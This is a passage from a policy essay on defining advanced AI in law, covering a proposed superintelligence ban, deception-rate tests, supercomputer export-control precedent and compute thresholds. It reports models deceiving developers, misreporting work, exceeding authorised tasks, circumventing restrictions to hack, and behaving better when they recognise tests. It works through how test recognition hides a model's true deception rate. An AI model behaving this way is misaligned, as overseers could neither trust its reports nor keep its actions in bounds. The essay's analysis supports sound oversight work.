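| Deceiving humans | Almost any language model can write a convincing lie | Yes, and it would apply to many weak models too |
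| Modifying its own functions | A programming agent may be able to edit the software that runs it | Unclear |

Reason reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. People could dispute whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason points out that the alternative, "automate", has no such qualifier.

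Astra is the clearest case. OpenAI released it on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

The two main definitions are less certain to apply. Leading models can solve open problems in mathematics, and a prosecutor could make a serious case that they match humans over "a broad range" of tasks, but would find it harder to prove that they beat humans at *most* tasks. No published evidence shows that any current model could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, and a full test of this ability would be too dangerous to run.

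The precursor list has the advantage of covering small specialised models. Model D, the hypothetical hacking assistant that no compute threshold covers, has a banned trait. Model B, the virus model that the state laws and the EU's systemic-risk category leave out, also has one if its designs would help someone make a biological weapon. The list also covers Model C, the chatbot that can help with a nerve agent. But it would also ban a harmless chatbot that can play a bluffing game.

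### Is covering today's models a mistake?

Reason objects that the bill would punish developers for what future systems might do rather than for harm that existing ones have caused. In a press release that Reason quotes, the sponsors state that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill bans both abilities, so by the sponsors' account it would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already developed.

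The sponsors can accept this and still defend the bill. They argue that companies are already losing control of their models, and Casar wants Congress to immediately ban "AI systems too powerful to control". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and points out that all three companies had said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous to handle. The sponsors think none has taken meaningful steps to do so, and that the law should therefore make them. Fortune also quotes a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who support a ban.

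On this view, the reason for the law is that current models already have the banned traits. The position is coherent, and Reason's objection doesn't refute it, because a law can ban dangerous conduct before it causes harm, as laws against dangerous driving do. But the bill's title suggests a ban on something that doesn't exist yet. If the sponsors want to remove existing products from the market, they should say so in the title and summary and give hospitals, businesses and other users time to replace them.

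The argument is also much stronger for some traits than for others. A model that can break into well-defended computers without human help is dangerous now. The capacity to deceive humans is too common to identify dangerous systems, and banning it would remove nearly every useful chatbot. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence but only monitor and restrict its precursors, an approach that suits traits that vary so much in danger.

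In November Casar favoured a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would avoid the problem with deception but would still be hard to draft. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A definition would have to distinguish an AI that designs its successor from one that fixes errors in a researcher's code.

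### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Violating the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations.

To convict an engineer, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the engineer had developed or possessed the system and that it displayed a banned trait. If the charge was recklessness, the prosecutor would usually also have to show that the engineer knew of a substantial risk that the system had the trait and ignored that risk without justification. Company records would often make the engineer's role easy to prove. Experts would argue about whether the system displayed the trait, since test results depend on the testers' tools, effort and number of attempts.

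Evidence of recklessness would often come from the company's own safety work. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. If the ban had been in force, that announcement would have been strong evidence that the company knew of the risk while it possessed the model. A company that had run no hacking tests could more easily have claimed ignorance, although a court might treat deliberate ignorance as reckless.

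A developer would have even less information before training. Under a ban on development, its staff might learn that they had committed a crime only when they tested the trained model. They could avoid this risk by training only models far weaker than existing ones, which may be what the sponsors want, but the text gives no figure for how much weaker the models would need to be.

The US Constitution also limits vague criminal laws, because people must have fair notice of what is illegal and the police must not have unlimited discretion. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court distinguished it from laws that apply a risk standard to what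 a defendant actually did.

The bill's specific traits are more likely to survive such a challenge, because experts can test whether an existing model can hack, for example. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is weaker. If the list of six traits only gives examples, a court would have to predict which other characteristics might contribute to a system that nobody has built. Better memory or a cheaper training method could qualify.

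A drafter could avoid much of this by making it a crime to disobey an order. The new department would test a model and, if it found a banned trait, notify the owner and set a deadline to remove the trait or destroy the model. Anyone who kept using the model after that would know exactly what was illegal. The change would fit the bill's design, since the department is already meant to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

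Supporters of the ban could reply that an order might come too late for a system able to overthrow a government. That is a good reason to keep a compute limit for the period before training, when nobody can test the system yet, but not to send engineers to prison over an ability they could not have predicted.

### Tendencies: why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A definition based on tendencies can distinguish a model that can deceive from one that often does. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on this basis in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception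 and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

An ability test would have justified the decision less well, because the models OpenAI had already released could also deceive people. The decision also came before customers could use the model, whereas an event definition would have applied only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A legal version of this test would need a number, because another company couldn't tell from "more deception" whether its own model would pass. It would also need a fixed point of comparison. If each new model is compared only with the previous one, a model that deceives often makes the standard easier for all later models.

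Low limits are expensive to check. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no deception at all, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that a model deceives its developer less than once in 1,000 tasks therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a single failure. For a limit of once in a million, it takes about three million. The trials must also cover different situations, since thousands of copies of one scenario reveal little about any other.

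The larger difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model deceives its developer in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never deceives in those. Its measured rate will be 0.5%, so a law with a limit of 1% would allow it, even though its real rate is five times the limit. More trials of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around 0.5% but would not bring the estimate closer to 5%.

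A model can also be dangerous when it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. In the incidents Anthropic examined, the developers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. A model that is careful whenever it believes its actions have consequences may still do damage when it wrongly believes they have none.

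Tendency tests also depend heavily on the developer's honesty, because the developer usually writes the scenarios, runs them and decides what counts as deception. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own test results. A less careful company could have used easier scenarios or classified the same answers as mistakes, and outsiders would have been unlikely to notice. A law with heavy penalties for a high rate of deception would give companies more reason to do this. A safer law would require a company to delay release and share its results with an independent tester, and would punish only hiding or falsifying them.

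If the rule applied only to release, a company could still use a deceptive model for its own research, where the model might have access to source code, security systems and the training of its successors. The rule should therefore also apply before a company gives a model wide internal access.

Internal use can also provide better evidence than tests, because a model has less reason to suspect an evaluation during ordinary tasks. A developer could record how often the model evades restrictions or misreports its work during these tasks and compare that rate with the test results. If the model deceives its developer in 0.5% of tests and 5% of real tasks, the regulator should disregard the lower figure and treat the difference as a warning that the model recognises tests.

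## Keeping a definition current

Any definition of advanced AI goes out of date as companies change how they train models and as testers find better methods. A legislature can put the definition in a statute and amend it, or let an agency write and revise the details.

Statutes are usually slower to change than agency rules because a bill can fail at many stages. Agencies can also hire specialists to revise a rule. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to several legal challenges that could defeat an agency's version. A threshold that is hard to change also helps companies that plan training runs years ahead.

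Legislatures can sometimes update a definition quickly. New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act's definition about three months after the governor signed it, as they had already agreed to do. A legislature can also describe the category in the statute and tell an agency to set and update the technical test.

### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has already tried to regulate a fast-moving technology with a number that officials could revise. In the 1990s it controlled exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to design weapons. The controls measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the history. The later thresholds in this table are for countries such as China, Russia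 and India.

| Date announced | Threshold in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
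| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Without the increases, the controls would have covered ordinary office equipment. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed of a 1992 "supercomputer".

Officials could at first raise the level quickly. The 1994 increase took effect on the day it was published, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) explains that the usual public consultation did not apply because the rule concerned military or foreign affairs. Congress slowed the process in 1997 with a law that required the President to justify an increase in a written report and wait six months before the new level applied to certain exports. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

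The reports did not ensure good decisions. The administration justified the jump to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers that fast. *Export Controls* (2002), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that only one of them was making such a server that May. The administration had relied on the industry's account, and an industry group had asked for the increase.

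Meanwhile the metric was failing because it ignored clusters, which buyers could build by linking many uncontrolled computers. Raising the threshold could not fix this. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the threshold for a single machine was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and invalid. Clusters were harder to run, however, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a single powerful machine.

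MTOPS was also an inaccurate measure of individual machines. It counted simple operations that cheap chips used for sound and video, and including them could make a computer look twice as good at scientific work as it was. It also did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for weapons research.

The government replaced MTOPS for computers in April 2006, more than ten years after a study it had commissioned called the measure poor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the replacement, which counts only high-precision operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector computers and 0.3 for others. The new threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector computer that performed 2 trillion high-precision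 operations per second scored 1.8 and needed a licence, while a non-vector computer with the same speed scored 0.6 and did not.

The revisions continued after the formula changed. The President reported another increase to Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and a further one in June 2016, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

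Officials also forgot an old threshold in a separate rule, which exempted controlled computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress. From 1998 the controls no longer covered computers that slow, so the exemption applied to nothing, but it stayed in the regulations until 2006. A drafter can avoid this by stating a threshold once and referring to it everywhere else. That is harder when several legislatures have copied the same number, as California, New York and Illinois have with 10^26.

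One important difference from AI is that computers only got faster, so the pressure was always to raise the threshold. With AI, there is reason to raise a compute threshold as more models exceed it, but also to lower it as training methods improve. An agency therefore needs the power to raise or lower the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would not let it do both.

### Who can change today's definitions

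None of the current mechanisms has yet changed a definition of advanced AI.

| Text | Who acts | What they can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | Amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators | Threshold still 10^25 after the July amendments |
| California, SB 53 | Department of Technology | Recommend changes to the legislature every year | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
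| New York, RAISE Act | State regulators | Make rules under the Act | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Federal officials | Recommend changes every year from 2028, and make rules | Not enacted |

The Commission has the strongest power to update a definition. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, it "shall adopt" delegated acts when they are necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This is quicker than passing a new law, but Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

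The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the compute threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act on 8 July but did not change the threshold.

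The phrase "state of the art" could justify moving the threshold in either direction. The largest training runs are now far above 10^25, which suggests raising it. But developers can now match the best models of 2023 with much less compute, which suggests lowering it. The Commission would have to decide whether it wants a short list of the newest models or a longer list of every model above a certain level of ability.

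Under California's review, the department can recommend a new definition of a frontier model or developer, but only the legislature can adopt it. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold in response to Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models, the old threshold will still apply until the legislature passes a bill.

New York's rulemaking power is harder to assess. An agency rule can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. The regulators could probably specify whether synthetic data counts towards the total, which would settle one of the disputes over compute. They probably could not replace 10^26 with 10^25 unless the statute expressly allows it.

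Under the House draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have made the yearly recommendations, and the Secretary of Commerce could have set criteria for when a modification to a model is "substantial", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the center, in consultation with companies, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, along with a process for updating it. She also warns that the separate definitions could diverge. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and New York did not, a developer with a model at 5×10^25 would owe reports only in California.

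### Limits on what a US agency can do

A federal agency usually has to make rules through a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, responds to them and publishes a final version, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. This can take several months to several years, and a White House review of economically important rules can add several months more.

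If the process took 18 months, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 2.6 to 15 before the rule took effect, assuming the rates of progress discussed earlier (1.9-fold to sixfold a year). A threshold that was right when the agency proposed it could therefore be too high by the time it applied.

Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the procedure or set a deadline. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. The supercomputer rules skipped notice and comment altogether, but an agency would find it harder to argue that a safety rule for American developers is a matter of foreign affairs.

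A court can also strike down the finished rule. Until 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so an agency's interpretation now prevails only if it persuades the judges.

A dispute about electric motors shows how an agency can settle what a statute's definition leaves unclear. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but did not define the term in enough detail to settle every case. In 2010 the department decided that it covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court upheld the rule because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable.

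Today the court would first ask whether Congress had given the department the power to define the term. If not, the judges would choose whichever of the two definitions better fits the statute. Similarly, suppose a federal law covered "the most advanced AI models" without saying who defines them, and an agency set a threshold of 3×10^25 operations. A company with a model at 5×10^25 could argue that only the top five models are "the most advanced". The judges, who might know very little about AI, would have to decide how many models the phrase covers.

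Congress can avoid most of this by expressly telling an agency to define the term. For this reason, *Legal Considerations* argues that Justice Kagan somewhat overstated the effect when she warned in her dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in AI regulation. But legislators can't always foresee which words will become ambiguous.

The major questions doctrine also limits agencies by requiring clear authorization from Congress before they decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a rule on carbon emissions from power plants. Deciding which AI companies need a licence could well be significant enough for the doctrine to apply.

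These are limits on federal agencies. State agencies answer to their own states' administrative law, and the Commission to EU law.

### Permission to change the number or the metric

A law may let an agency change a threshold but not what the threshold measures. The final version of SB 1047 let a California agency set new compute figures, but not replace compute with another measure or change the $100 million cost test. If a developer had trained dangerous models cheaply with very little compute, the agency could not have covered them by lowering the compute figure, because they would still have fallen below the cost test.

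Executive Order 14110 used broader wording, telling the Secretary of Commerce to define a "set of technical conditions" and update it. But even that wording might not be broad enough in a statute. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law with the same wording. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then somebody invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little compute, and the agency tries to add a capability test. A sceptical court could find that Congress had not clearly authorized such a large expansion of the licensing scheme.

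The supercomputer controls raised the same issue, because the 1997 law referred to a performance level in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). McLoughlin and Fergusson warned in January 2006 that a new metric might need congressional approval. Rather than seek approval, the administration sent Congress the report that the law required for a new number, and changed the formula as well. The export controls mattered little by then. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new formula to cut applications by about 90%, which amounted to only six fewer in six months. An AI agency that tried the same approach would face companies with far more money at stake.

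Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold, but replacing compute entirely would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

A better US statute would expressly let the agency change both the number and the metric, and would list the metrics it may use, such as training compute, a capability index or a test for a named hazard. The list would give courts the clear authorization they look for. It would also limit the agency's discretion, which would help if the Supreme Court became stricter about Congress handing its powers to agencies. Congress could keep some democratic control by requiring a report and a 60-day wait before each change, as it did for supercomputers.

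### Thresholds that move by themselves

A definition can also contain a formula that updates the threshold without a new rule. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their version, the regulator would look up the largest run at the start of a three-month period, and the rule would cover any model trained in that period with at least that much compute. Developers would then know the threshold before they begin.

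The median forecast is that this moving threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35, while the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. A steady number would make it easier for a regulator to plan its staff and budget.

The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest would probably vary more than the median suggests. Kumar and Manning's historical data include 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, their model gives a median of 31, because the largest run they recorded that year, GPT-4o's, was small compared with the total compute developers used for training.

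The opposite happens when one developer trains a far larger model than everyone else. Suppose companies are about to train 15 models, and the largest run so far used 5×10^26 operations. The threshold is a tenth of that, 5×10^25, and all 15 models are above it. If another company finishes a run of 4×10^27 operations just before the period begins, the threshold rises to 4×10^26.

| Training compute | Number of models | Covered when the largest run is 5×10^26 | Covered when the largest run is 4×10^27 |
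|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3×10^26 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2×10^26 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.2×10^26 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6×10^25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 1 |

Fourteen models fall outside the rule because a competitor bought more chips. If one of them can help an amateur make a nerve agent, it is as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered ten of the 15 in both cases. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

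A regulator could reduce the problem by setting the threshold relative to the fifth-largest training run, so that a single outlier would barely move it. The regulator would also need reliable figures for the largest runs, including secret ones. If it relied on public estimates that were three times too high, as some estimates for Claude models may have been, the threshold would be three times too high.

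A relative compute threshold also has the main weakness of a fixed one. If the largest runs now use about 10^27 operations, as David Sacks said in November 2026, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 10^26, the same as California's, and would miss the same Claude models.

### Removing models that regulators understand

Under the epistemic approach described earlier, which follows US law on "new" chemicals, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it and added it to a list.

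*Legal Considerations* suggests that a law could set out a process for a regulator to classify models, instead of relying on a proxy. For example, any model that scored higher on a capability index than every model on the regulator's list might start as "new". The developer would submit test results, outside researchers would study the model for several months, and the regulator would then publish its findings and add the model to the list. A later model with similar abilities could get a shorter review.

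A model that leaves the category should still be regulated. If the review of Model C, the hypothetical chatbot from earlier sections, found that it could help with a nerve agent, the regulator would understand that danger well. Model C should then move to a second category with specific safeguards against chemical weapons. Broad testing is useful until someone knows what a model can do, after which targeted safeguards become useful.

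The comparison with chemicals is weakest after the review. A listed chemical keeps the same structure, but customers can give a model new tools or train it further, and researchers may discover abilities that the reviewers missed. The regulator would therefore need the power to return a model to the "new" category. It would also need enough staff to keep up with new models. If 15 arrived each year and it could study only ten, 20 would be waiting after four years, and they would be in the category mainly because the regulator lacked the staff to study them.

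### Definitions that companies can change in a day

A company can rewrite a threshold in its own safety framework as soon as the responsible executives or directors agree. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research twice within five months in 2026, which no agency could have done through notice and comment. This speed helps when a company discovers a new danger or learns that a test no longer works, but it also lets the company loosen a threshold that one of its models is about to cross.

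The state laws make this power more important. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that changes its framework also changes part of its legal duty. The House draft would have given developers 30 days to publish a material change, much as the state laws do. A company can therefore loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and tell the public almost a month later.

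A legislature could let companies tighten a threshold immediately but require them to publish any change that loosens one 30 days before it takes effect. This would keep most of the speed of company updates.
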